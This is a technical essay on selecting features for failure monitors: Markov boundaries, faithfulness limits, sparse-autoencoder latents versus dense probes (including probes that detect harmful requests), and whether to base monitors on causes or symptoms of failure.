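If λ is zero, this resembles ordinary faithfulness for Gaussian data. If λ is larger, tests can detect the dependences with fewer cases. By the earlier formula for Fisher's test, detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 four times out of five takes about 800 cases, and detecting one of 0.03 as often takes about 8,700.

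Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, measured how often random systems meet this condition. They generated random causal graphs, computed each variable from its parents with a randomly initialised neural network plus noise, and used rank correlations because the relations were nonlinear. With six variables and an average of about one neighbour each, about half of the distributions met the condition at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1. The proportion fell as the graphs became larger or denser.

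They then tested whether a neural network could recover the graph. They used 90 data sets with five variables and trained a separate network for each pairing of a variable with a possible set of parents. This let them score every possible graph, so a poor search could not explain the failures to recover the right one. The fitted networks also had the same design as those that generated the data.

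| Cases | Graphs recovered, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

A graph counts as recovered if it implies the right conditional independences, even if the data can't determine the direction of every arrow. With 8,000 cases, almost a quarter of the edges were still wrong on average. The estimated λ was around 0.2 for data sets that needed only 20 cases and below 0.05 for all those that needed 8,000. In a separate experiment on ten-variable graphs, the average error of four existing methods tended to be lower when λ was higher (rank correlation −0.46).

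Olko and colleagues conclude that this approach to causal discovery has reached fundamental limits. They may be right about recovering whole graphs, but a monitor needs much less. With six variables, λ-strong faithfulness covers 240 relations (15 pairs, each with 16 possible conditioning sets), and a boundary search for one target tests only a few of them. The weak dependences also matter less for prediction, since a partial correlation of 0.03 explains less than 0.1% of the remaining variance.

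Rare events are a partial exception. A feature that is on in one frame in 1,000 and raises the failure rate from 1% to 10% also has a correlation of about 0.03. Only about 1% of failures occur when it is on, so missing it would hardly change recall. It could still be worth monitoring if those failures are especially harmful. To find it, engineers would need more examples of that condition, for instance from a simulator, because ordinary data would contain very few.

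### Features that follow exactly from others

Cluitmans's driving monitor reads two successive distances, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and their difference v, the speed. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so if the target depends on both distances, the sets {$d_1$, $d_2$}, {$d_1$, v} and {$d_2$, v} are equivalent. Discarding every number that adds no information given the other two would therefore discard all three. A search for identical or highly correlated pairs could miss this redundancy.

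Exact relations can also break the tests. The formula for partial correlation divides by $\sqrt{1-\rho_{AC}^2}$, which is zero when A is an exact linear function of the conditioning feature C. If the relation is almost exact, the test uses the small part of A that C doesn't predict, which may be mostly rounding error. Before testing, engineers can try to predict each candidate from the others. If the prediction is perfect, they can remove that candidate and record which features determine it. In the driving example, they might keep the speed and drop the earlier distance, because a rule about speed is easier to read.

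Neural networks inevitably contain exact relations. If a network involves no randomness, its input determines every activation, so activations give no extra information to a monitor that already reads the whole input. The input is then a Markov blanket for any failure, but for a language model it might be thousands of words long. Activations can still be extremely useful, because a simple classifier can't repeat the network's calculations.

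The same argument applies between layers. The complete state of one layer determines the next, so the later layer adds no information for a monitor that reads the earlier one in full. But five activations from one layer rarely determine the next layer's features exactly, so a monitor that reads only five features from each layer may gain information from both. Which layer is necessary therefore depends on which other features the monitor may read and how complex its classifier may be.

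Latents add further exact relations, because an SAE computes all its latents from the same activations. In SAEs that keep only the K largest entries, any combination with more than K active latents also has zero probability, so strict positivity fails by design.

### Latents that split, absorb or hedge

How SAE latents divide up concepts depends on the dictionary. In feature splitting, a small dictionary might have one latent for computer code, while a larger one has separate latents for Python, HTML and other languages. If code in general predicts a failure, a monitor needs one latent from the small dictionary but several from the large one. Each of those several latents covers inputs that the others miss, so they aren't copies of one another.

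Feature absorption leaves gaps in what a general latent detects. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to represent cities in the United States but doesn't activate on New York or Detroit, which have their own latents. This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent is active than when two are. Suppose a system often fails on questions about American cities, and 30% of those questions concern New York or Detroit. A monitor that reads only the general latent would miss that 30%, even though the latent's label suggests that it covers every American city.

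Chanin and colleagues describe a different problem, feature hedging, which arises when the dictionary is too small to give every concept its own latent. In one of their toy models, a direction $f_1$ occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with a second direction $f_2$ in another 10%. For example, $f_1$ could be code and $f_2$ an error message inside code. The SAE has a single latent, which should ideally represent code and ignore the error message.

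If the latent points in the direction $\cos\theta\,f_1+\sin\theta\,f_2$, and the SAE uses this direction both to read and to rebuild the activations, the average squared error is

$$0.5-0.3\cos^2\theta-0.1(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2.$$

A latent that points purely along the code direction (θ = 0) gives an error of 0.10. The error is lowest, about 0.07, at an angle of 17 degrees, so the SAE does better by mixing some of the error-message direction into the latent. At that angle, the latent's value is 0.96 for ordinary code and 1.25 for code with an error message.

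Someone would probably label the latent "code", and tests on new texts would support that label. Yet a selection algorithm might choose the latent for a monitor because how strongly it responds indicates error messages, and an on/off version would lose that information. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the mixture is negative, so a latent can respond less strongly because a seemingly unrelated concept is present.

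To measure hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text. They measured how much of the difference between the two SAEs' old latents lay along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. The result should be positive if the old latents had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones took over.

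Measured hedging on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024, was positive at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much higher at 4,096 latents or fewer. The exact amount is uncertain because random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Trained latents tend to point where the activations vary most, so some overlap could occur without hedging.

Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries and hedging gets worse in narrower ones, so changing the width doesn't solve both problems. Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved these SAEs by adjusting the weight given to each part, but both problems remained.

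Two SAEs trained on the same activations but from different random initial weights usually learn partly different latents. An engineer can check how much this matters by training a second SAE, selecting features again and comparing the new latents with the old ones. Latent indices don't correspond across SAEs, so the engineer has to compare latents by their directions and the inputs that activate them.

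For these reasons, "this latent is necessary" is usually too strong a claim. If a latent appears in every boundary found, an engineer can call it indispensable only among the candidates tested, because another layer or dictionary might supply a replacement. Testing whether the monitored network itself depends on the latent requires an intervention and a check for self-repair.

### When redundancy matters

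If the monitor only needs to predict well, redundant features don't matter as long as they remain exact copies. When brightness always equals glare, {G, D, S} and {B, D, S} produce the same alarms, and a complete list of boundaries wouldn't catch any more failures.

The choice of feature still affects the explanation. A rule that mentions glare suggests putting a hood over the lens, but a rule that mentions brightness doesn't. If the engineer knows that the two features are interchangeable, neither rule looks like evidence that only the feature it mentions matters.

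The choice between identical features also matters if one of them later changes. The early-warning monitor that reads only glare catches 80 of 120 failures, and one that reads only brightness does equally well as long as the two features are identical. If a camera update then makes the brightness reading permanently low, the brightness monitor catches none, while the glare monitor still catches 80. Nobody could have told from the original data which monitor would keep working after the update.

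An engineer who has found both copies can guard against this by having the monitor read one and logging the other. The two copies agreed in every frame of the original data, so any disagreement means something has changed, even before anyone has labelled a new failure.

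## Select a few features from language-model activations

A monitor can draw on thousands of language-model activations for every token, or tens of thousands of SAE latents. The usual way to choose among them is sparse probing, which is much simpler than searching for a Markov boundary. It ranks the features one at a time, keeps the best k and trains a small classifier on those. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee and others applied it to neurons and, by setting k to 1, identified individual neurons that responded to a single concept. Researchers have since applied the same procedure to latents, hoping that a few of them will be both accurate and readable.

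### The usual procedure

1. Run the model on labelled texts and record the activations at one layer.
2. Pass each token's activations through an SAE, unless the candidates are neurons.
3. Combine the tokens so that each text has one value per feature.
4. Rank the features by how much they differ between the two classes.
5. Keep the top k and fit a logistic regression on them.

The third step, pooling, can change the result a good deal. Suppose a latent has the value 10 on one token of a 200-token text and zero on the rest. Its maximum over the text is 10, its mean is 0.05, and its value on the last token is probably zero. Reading only the last token works if the model has carried the relevant information forward to it. SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, uses the mean (Liu and Han, 2026, *ICA Lens*).

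For the ranking, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use the difference between class averages. If $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training texts with and without the target property, and $z_{ji}$ is the value of latent i on text j, the score is

$$\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1}z_{ji}-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0}z_{ji}\right|.$$

Researchers still used this ranking in 2026, for example in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026).

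The score depends on the scale of each latent. Suppose latent A has the value 50 on 10% of failures, latent B has the value 2 on 90% of failures, and both are zero on every normal case. A scores 5 and B scores 1.8, so A ranks first although it detects far fewer failures. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) divides each feature by its average nonzero value before ranking, which would change A's score to 0.1 and B's to 0.9. It also ranks on the training data alone. If the ranking also used the test cases, latents that fit them by luck would make the probe look better than it is.

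This procedure never tests conditional independence. It is a one-at-a-time filter whether it ranks features by the difference in averages or by mutual information, the other common score. In the glare example, it would again keep brightness and drop the sensor fault, and the logistic regression could not restore it.

A sparse regression at least considers the latents together. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches on detecting harmful requests. They chose latents using either the difference in averages or a regression with a LASSO-style penalty, then fitted an unpenalised model to the chosen latents. The results were similar. Choosing the latents jointly evidently added little on that task, though we can't tell from this how a boundary search would have done.

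Most of these experiments predict a property of the text, such as its topic, rather than a failure of the model. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies a classifier's errors, which are closer to what a monitor would predict. Its tool ranks latents by the classifier's error rate on all the texts that activate each one. A latent that is active on only two texts can top this ranking if the classifier got both wrong, so an engineer also needs to check how often each latent is active, which the tool displays. In a pilot with five PhD students, some participants found latents with high error rates where the classifier's confusion looked reasonable. They couldn't tell from the short snippets on screen whether the classifier or the label was wrong.

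### A toolkit with and without latents

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, on 113 yes/no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one statement logically followed from another. They took activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from 2024, at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used either 16 latents for readability or 128 for accuracy.

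Their test simulates a practitioner who already has five kinds of dense classifier: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner picks the method with the highest AUC on validation data and measures its AUC on test data. The researchers repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. This is stricter than training many SAE probes and reporting the one that does best on test data, since that probe may have done best by chance.

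With plenty of data and balanced classes, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. This didn't surprise the researchers, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. They expected latents to help where a dense probe is hard to train.

| Difficulty | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful improvement |
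| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | no meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | no meaningful improvement |
| Changed inputs | eight tasks with, for example, another language or altered names | often worse than logistic regression |

In the tests with wrong labels and changed inputs, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other tests, the toolkit did use the latents, choosing an SAE probe on as many as 40 tasks under some conditions.

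The comparison is strong evidence about ordinary classification but weaker evidence about rare failures. Even its most imbalanced classes had one positive in twenty, and a monitor may have to find one failure in a thousand cases. Newer SAEs may also do better. Kantamneni and colleagues tried eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, and the later ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

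### When the inputs change

One of the eight tasks with changed inputs was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that its activity depended on the language.

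Such losses could also occur because some latents are related to the target only by accident. To test this, the researchers had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task, then dropped the least relevant. Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another. The original losses were much larger, so removing suspicious latents would not have solved the problem.

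Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful, a target that matters more for monitoring. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on similar prompts and on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's refusals, and the second test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The researchers also turned harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A probe that recognised only dangerous vocabulary would have wrongly flagged these prompts.

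| Probe | Training and similar prompts | Prompts from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | could not fit the training data | below the dense probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | near perfect | distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense linear probe | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of at least 0.999 |

Just five latents closed most of the gap, so the inspectable version of this detector is reasonably accurate. But it lost accuracy on new kinds of prompts, while the dense probe did not. The researchers had predicted the reverse because they thought a dense probe, with thousands of weights, could pick up many accidental patterns in the training data, whereas a few latents would capture only the main concepts.

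The researchers offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents. The SAE may also have failed to learn the right concepts, or it may represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones. A further experiment supports the idea that the SAE loses important information. When the researchers trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on similar prompts but by 0.048 on the others. After the larger drop, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, compared with 0.1% or less for the probe trained on the original activations. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the drop only from 0.048 to 0.039.

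*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests the second explanation on artificial activations whose true features are known. Dense probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Every target is a single feature, so the complexity of the concept can't explain the gap. The dense probes had more than a million training examples and covered only the most frequent features, so the gap may differ for rare ones.

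### Studies in which latents did better

Jack Gallifant and others reported in 2025 that classifiers trained on latents beat classifiers trained on activations, on tasks that included safety-related ones. Goodfire reached a similar conclusion with a detector it built to find personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. The figures below come from Goodfire's own report, *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Goodfire develops interpretability methods, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

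| Study | Latents the classifier reads | Tokens it reads | Dense comparison | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 | last | five methods on the last token | dense |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 | mainly the maximum over all tokens | linear probe | dense |
| Gallifant and others | all, as on/off values | pooled over all tokens | last token only | latents |
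| Goodfire | all 32,768 | each token separately | boosted trees and attention probes | latents |

Both positive results in the table come from classifiers that could use the whole dictionary rather than being limited to a small set of features. These results are evidence that latents can be a good input for a classifier, but an inspector can't check 32,768 labels.

The dense comparison also matters. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found a slight advantage for latents in detecting dangerous biology questions, after taking each latent's maximum over the text. They treated the raw activations in the same way. That handicaps the dense probe, because a single activation usually has no meaning of its own and neither does its maximum. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better dense probe, with the score

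$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}},$$

where $x_t$ is the list of activations at token t. The weights q learn which tokens matter, and v learns what to look for in them. Against dense probes on the last token alone, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks when they also read only the last token and on 19.6% when they used the maximum over all tokens. Once the toolkit included the new dense probe, their share fell to 8.7%.

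In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the two conflicting studies both examined pooling, so pooling alone can't explain their disagreement. Settling it would require using the same model, data, feature selection and classifier in both. Until then, we can't conclude that the results differ just because Gallifant and others compared pooled latents with a weak baseline.

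The Goodfire result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its comparison included attention probes. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained everything on synthetic messages and tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. Recall fell much less on real data with the latents than with the raw activations. A smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the latents when detections needed exact boundaries, and beat them when covering half of the item was enough.

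Goodfire suggests four reasons for the difference from earlier work:

- The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than the changes in other studies.
- Its dictionary was only eight times as wide as the list of activations, which may have reduced feature splitting.
- The detector judged single tokens, not whole texts.
- Much of the data was in Japanese, which the underlying model handles less well.

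The last reason fits Goodfire's own results, since raw activations did better than latents on English-only synthetic data. The second reason is uncertain. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary width hardly affected accuracy under ordinary conditions, but for changed inputs they tested only one dictionary, about 37 times as wide as the activations. Goodfire's description of the third difference is partly wrong, because Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token in their main experiments, not a maximum over the text.

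The type of classifier may have contributed too. Goodfire's best classifier for latents was a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Trees test one number at a time, which suits latents better than raw activations. Goodfire did find, though, that boosted trees worked better than logistic regression on the activations. A random forest is also harder to read than a short weighted list, even if every latent has a good label.

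### Accuracy with 1, 20 and 100 latents

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports accuracy on four text-classification tasks, including film-review sentiment and news topics. The table gives approximate averages for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024.

| Features | Accuracy | Errors per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent | 58% | 42 |
| 20 latents | 79% | 21 |
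| 100 latents | 83% | 17 |
| All activations | 86% | 14 |

Using twenty latents instead of one halves the errors. Adding another eighty removes only four more errors per 100 texts and produces a list that few people would read. With twenty latents, the error rate is still about 50% higher than the dense probe's.

The paper is mainly about the few enormous activations that language models produce, which often have little connection to the content of the text. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, these activations put 70% to 99.9% of all the variation along a single direction. Many SAEs use dozens of latents to represent this direction, and a second SAE trained from another random start uses different latents.

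This matters for engineers who rank latents by how much the language model's performance drops when they set a latent to zero. In the five worst-affected models, at least 43 of the top 50 latents in such a ranking had no counterpart in a second SAE, on average, compared with 19 to 27 for a random 50. Engineers who named the top latents would mostly be naming accidents of training. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE largely fixed the problem, but it changed the average accuracy of 20-latent probes by less than one percentage point in every model. The latents for those probes were ranked by mutual information with the label, which may not favour the unstable ones. Ranking latents by their relation to the failure is therefore safer for a monitor than ranking them by their importance to the model.

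Finding good latents may not require an SAE. Liu and Han use independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method from the 1990s. It first rescales the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and vary equally. It then rotates them to find directions whose values look least like a bell curve, for instance because they are close to zero on most tokens and large on a few. ICA can return no more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, so Gemma 2 2B yields at most 2,304, whereas its public SAE has about 16,000 latents.

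With the same number of selected features, ICA was competitive with public SAEs on eight data sets and three small models. The comparison didn't include a dense probe, so it doesn't show whether ICA narrows the gap between selected features and such a probe. ICA directions can also be readable. A second expert tested 127 labels that the first annotator was highly confident in, and found 121 supported and six partly supported. Engineers can use ICA to compute candidate features for a model that has no public SAE, with a fraction of the compute needed to train one.

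*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with all such scores. When some components of an SAE were kept at their random starting values throughout training, its best single latent was about as accurate as that of fully trained SAEs. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any given concept by chance. Such a latent can still be useful in a monitor if it works on new data, but its accuracy doesn't prove that the SAE has found a concept the model uses.

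### Latents as on/off switches

A rule based only on whether a latent is active is easier to read than one with weights and thresholds. Kantamneni and colleagues tried on/off latents and found they did not help significantly. Gallifant and others used them in their more accurate classifiers but also pooled over tokens and kept the full dictionary, so the gain can't be attributed to the on/off coding.

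If pooling counts a latent as "on" when it is active anywhere in the text, almost every latent will be on in a long text. A latent with an independent 1% chance of being active on each token would be on in 87% of 200-token texts. Real activations cluster, so the true share would be lower, but a threshold above zero or a count of active tokens will often be more informative.

### What an inspector gains from named latents

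On present evidence, a dense probe is the best starting point for an engineer who wants the most accurate alarm. It also takes little compute, since it needs no SAE. A few named latents are worth using instead only if a person can learn enough from them, which depends on their labels. One latent detected texts about Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If each label independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 77% for a probe with five labels and 44% for one with 16.

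Inspecting latents has nevertheless exposed real faults in data sets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful prompt in their data was an instruction, so a probe trained on these prompts could have learned to treat questions as safe. The team removed this and other differences in format before the experiments described above, so the latents contributed to the dense probe's excellent results. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

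Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar cue in a task that separates human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But they also found this cue without an SAE, by running the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and checking where it scored highest, which was on punctuation.

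Latents also helped reveal wrong labels. In a well-known data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent often marked a sentence as ungrammatical when its label was "grammatical", and the latent was usually right. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was more accurate than logistic regression on the activations. All three had about the same accuracy overall. Using fewer features apparently made it harder for a probe to learn the labellers' mistakes. The earlier test with randomly flipped labels showed no such benefit, perhaps because real labelling mistakes follow patterns that a flexible probe can learn. Here too, when the researchers checked where logistic regression disagreed with the labels, they found many of the same mislabelled sentences.

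These cues could therefore be recovered from the dense probes too, but nobody had looked for them there first. Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, add in a blog post that the search was considerably easier with latents, because public tools already display the texts that activate each one. They also expect the dense method to miss some cues. A dense probe gives one score per text, so the highest-scoring texts mainly reveal its strongest cue, and a spurious cue ranked second or third could go unnoticed. A ranked list of latents would show that cue separately. An engineer can therefore use the list to clean the training data even if the deployed monitor is dense.

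## Choose between causes and symptoms of failure

A monitor can predict a failure from its causes, such as glare, or from its symptoms, such as a disagreement between the estimators. In the glare example, the Markov boundary contains glare, the disagreement, and the sensor fault, which also causes the estimators to disagree. While conditions match the training data, an engineer can use all three in the monitor and has no reason to prefer causes. The difference matters when conditions change, or when the engineer wants to prevent failures as well as predict them.

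### What survives a change of conditions

If ageing hardware raises the rate of sensor faults from 10% to 50%, the probability of failure given a disagreement falls from 0.56 to 0.25, because most disagreements then come from faults. The probability of failure given a disagreement and no fault stays at 0.85.

Suppose the fault rate stays at 10%, but a software update makes the estimators disagree more often for no reason. In normal frames without a fault, the chance of a disagreement rises from 0.02 to 0.20. The 0.85 then falls to 0.35, so reading the fault no longer helps, and only the link from glare to failure still holds.

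The table compares three alarm rules under these changes and one more, in which an unlogged problem such as fog raises the failure rate from 5% to 30% when there is no glare. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

| Conditions | Disagreement | Disagreement without a fault | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82%, 56% | 72%, 85% | 67%, 40% |
| Faults in half of all frames | 88%, 25% | 40%, 85% | 67%, 40% |
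| More disagreements for no reason | 82%, 31% | 72%, 35% | 67%, 40% |
| New, unlogged cause of failure | 82%, 81% | 72%, 95% | 25%, 40% |

Recall can change even when the probability is stable. When faults become common, the middle rule keeps its precision but misses far more failures, because it never raises an alarm during a fault. The third row should favour causes, but the glare rule wins only narrowly. Needless disagreements are ten times as common as before, and the middle rule still catches six more failures per 1,000 frames, though it raises 38 more false alarms. Symptoms can reveal a failure whose cause nobody thought of. In the last row, the glare rule misses three quarters of the failures.

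### The rule behind the numbers

For any causal graph in which the monitor can read all the relevant variables, the probability of failure given the boundary M is proportional to

$$P(y\mid \text{parents of } Y)\prod_{C}P(C\mid \text{parents of } C),$$

where C runs over the children of Y, and Y takes the value y wherever it appears as a parent. The formula contains no term for how common glare or sensor faults are. A monitor that reads the full boundary therefore keeps the right probabilities when those frequencies change. It loses them when a symptom starts to arise in a different way, because that changes a factor in the product. A monitor that reads only causes depends on the first factor alone. Neither kind is safe if the first factor changes, for instance because engineers retrain the monitored system.

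We can also see this by adding the environment E to the graph as a variable. If E affects only how often glare or faults occur, it stays outside the boundary. But if E directly affects the disagreement, it becomes another parent of a child of the failure (a spouse), so a monitor that can't read E is missing part of the boundary.

This explains why researchers seem to contradict each other even though each is right about the changes they have in mind. *Learning Causal Representations for Robust Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the whole boundary keeps its relation to the target in new conditions. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) argues that a model built on the boundary works only if nobody intervenes on the symptoms.

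The rule also holds only if the monitor uses every feature in the boundary. A monitor that uses only disagreement and fault leaves out glare, so if glare rises from 20% to 60% of frames, the probability of failure given a disagreement and no fault rises from 0.85 to 0.93. If the monitor can't read glare and uses brightness instead, the same increase in glare raises the risk of failure after a high brightness reading from 29% to 38%.

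### Invariant prediction

The formal case for causes is about the worst case. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state it as

$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\big],$$

where θ stands for the predictor's weights, ℓ is its loss, and Q ranges over every distribution that someone could produce by setting the features to arbitrary values. It assumes that the features include every direct cause of the target and that the mechanism behind the target stays the same. A predictor that uses symptoms can do much better under mild changes, but its loss has no such limit.

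In 2016 Jonas Peters and others used the same idea to look for causes. Their method takes data from several environments and keeps every set of features for which the target's distribution, conditional on those features, is the same in each environment. Any feature that appears in all of the remaining sets is a likely cause.

In the glare example, suppose there are three environments: the original, one with glare in 60% of frames, and one with more needless disagreements. The second environment rules out every set without glare, and the third rules out every set that contains both glare and disagreement. Four sets remain, and glare is the only feature they share. With only the original environment and the one with more sensor faults, the method would find nothing, because the failure rate is 12% in both and even the empty set would remain.

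A monitor can still keep some symptoms. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) splits the boundary into features whose relation to the target is stable and those whose relation is unstable. The stable blanket is the set of features with the lowest squared error among those that generalise across the environments. It is the whole boundary if only the frequencies of glare and faults vary, but it contains just glare if the way disagreements arise varies too. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the idea to hidden variables and feedback loops but leaves open how to find the best set from data.

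For a monitor, the environments might be different airports, camera models or software versions. An engineer who has failures from several of them can check whether the relation between a symptom and failure stays the same. With failures from only one, the engineer has to decide by judging what is likely to change.

### Experiments for and against causes

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training but misleads in the test. In *Integrating Markov Blanket Discovery into Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that ordinary training reached 85.7% accuracy on familiar data but 10.3% on the test. They then trained a network to turn each image into a short list of variables, and estimated which of these were the label's parents (its direct causes) and which made up its Markov boundary,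 which also includes its direct effects. Test accuracy was 69.8% using only the parents and 74.1% using the boundary. Dropping colour therefore raised accuracy far more than keeping the label's effects did. The 4.3-point difference between the two sets is weak evidence about real symptoms, because both sets are estimates and Yin and colleagues chose a significance level at which the boundary included all the parents.

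On real data, using only causes has made predictors less accurate. Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and politics, each with a natural change of domain, such as a different group of patients. They used published research to sort the features into causes, arguable causes and effects of the target. For diabetes, the causes included education and past smoking, and the effects included high blood pressure and heart disease. On all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature were more accurate than predictors that used only causes, both in the original domain and in the new one. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causes-only predictors when the domain changed. Adding the target's known effects to its causes improved accuracy in the new domain.

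Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these tasks never tested the theory. They looked at the three data sets with the largest gaps and found that many of the supposed causes had changed their relation to the target, while many other features had not. A true and complete set of causes should have kept its relation, so hidden common causes or wrong classifications are likely. Their simulation shows when the result reverses. The target is

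$$y=ax+s\,b\cdot r+\text{noise},$$

where x is the cause, r the other features, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test, the predictor with all the features won. When it changed to −1, the predictor with only x won.

If the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the formula gives an extra squared error of $(1-s)^2\lVert b\rVert^2$ with all the features and $s^2\lVert b\rVert^2$ with only the cause. These are equal when s is one half, so dropping the other features reduces the error only if their link to the target loses more than half its strength. We can learn little about causality itself from the simulation, because the equation would be the same if r were a second cause whose effect had changed.

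Both sides accept the theory but disagree about how often its conditions hold. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods, which is reasonable for tabular data given their 16 results. But a monitor's engineers sometimes know more than a survey analyst does. For example, they may know that next month's update will change the estimators.

Some newer results support using causal information without restricting the monitor to causes. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it constructs new features. Under artificial changes that left the causal mechanisms intact, its predictors lost a quarter to a third as much performance as the strongest correlation-based methods. Under real changes of US state and year, they kept 91% to 95% of their original performance. The second result is more informative because the artificial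 test favours the method by design.

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) builds short, rule-based classifiers that a person can read from features whose relation to the target is invariant. On four of six real data sets, these classifiers used more causal features than ordinary set covering machines did, but the paper reports the usual loss of accuracy from relying on causes alone.

On this evidence, engineers should use the full boundary by default. They should drop a symptom when they have a specific reason to expect that it will soon arise in a different way, but keep at least one symptom if failures may have unlogged causes.

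### Causes of the output are not causes of failure

The causes of a monitored system's failures are easy to confuse with the causes of its outputs. A runway in the image causes a detector to report a runway, but that report is correct, and a monitor that raised an alarm at every runway would be useless. Conversely, if a pedestrian steps into the road and the detector still reports a clear road, the pedestrian has caused a failure by making the unchanged output wrong.

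Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025) address the question about outputs in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. Their method is for analysts who can query a system but can't see inside it, and it allows for unmeasured common causes. The details below come from the 2020 version of the paper.

1. Train or obtain the system and record its output for many inputs.
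2. Label each input with features that a person understands, such as the shape of a bird's wing.
3. Run the FCI algorithm on these features and the output, with the constraint that the output can't cause a feature.
4. Read off the type of link between each feature and the output.

FCI starts with a link between every pair of variables, deletes a link when the pair is independent given some set of other variables, and infers directions from the pattern that remains. A one-way arrow from a feature to the output means the feature influences the output. A two-headed arrow between them means they share a hidden common cause. An arrow with a circle at its start means the data are consistent with influence, a hidden common cause, or both.

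Sani and colleagues tested this on 5,000 artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. The correct response depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely. A neural network trained on the pixels was right 81% of the time. The researchers then left circles off the list of features, as an analyst might by mistake. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output. It also correctly joined rectangles to the output by a two-headed arrow, which means that something missing from the list influenced both. A filter based on correlation would have kept rectangles as a useful feature.

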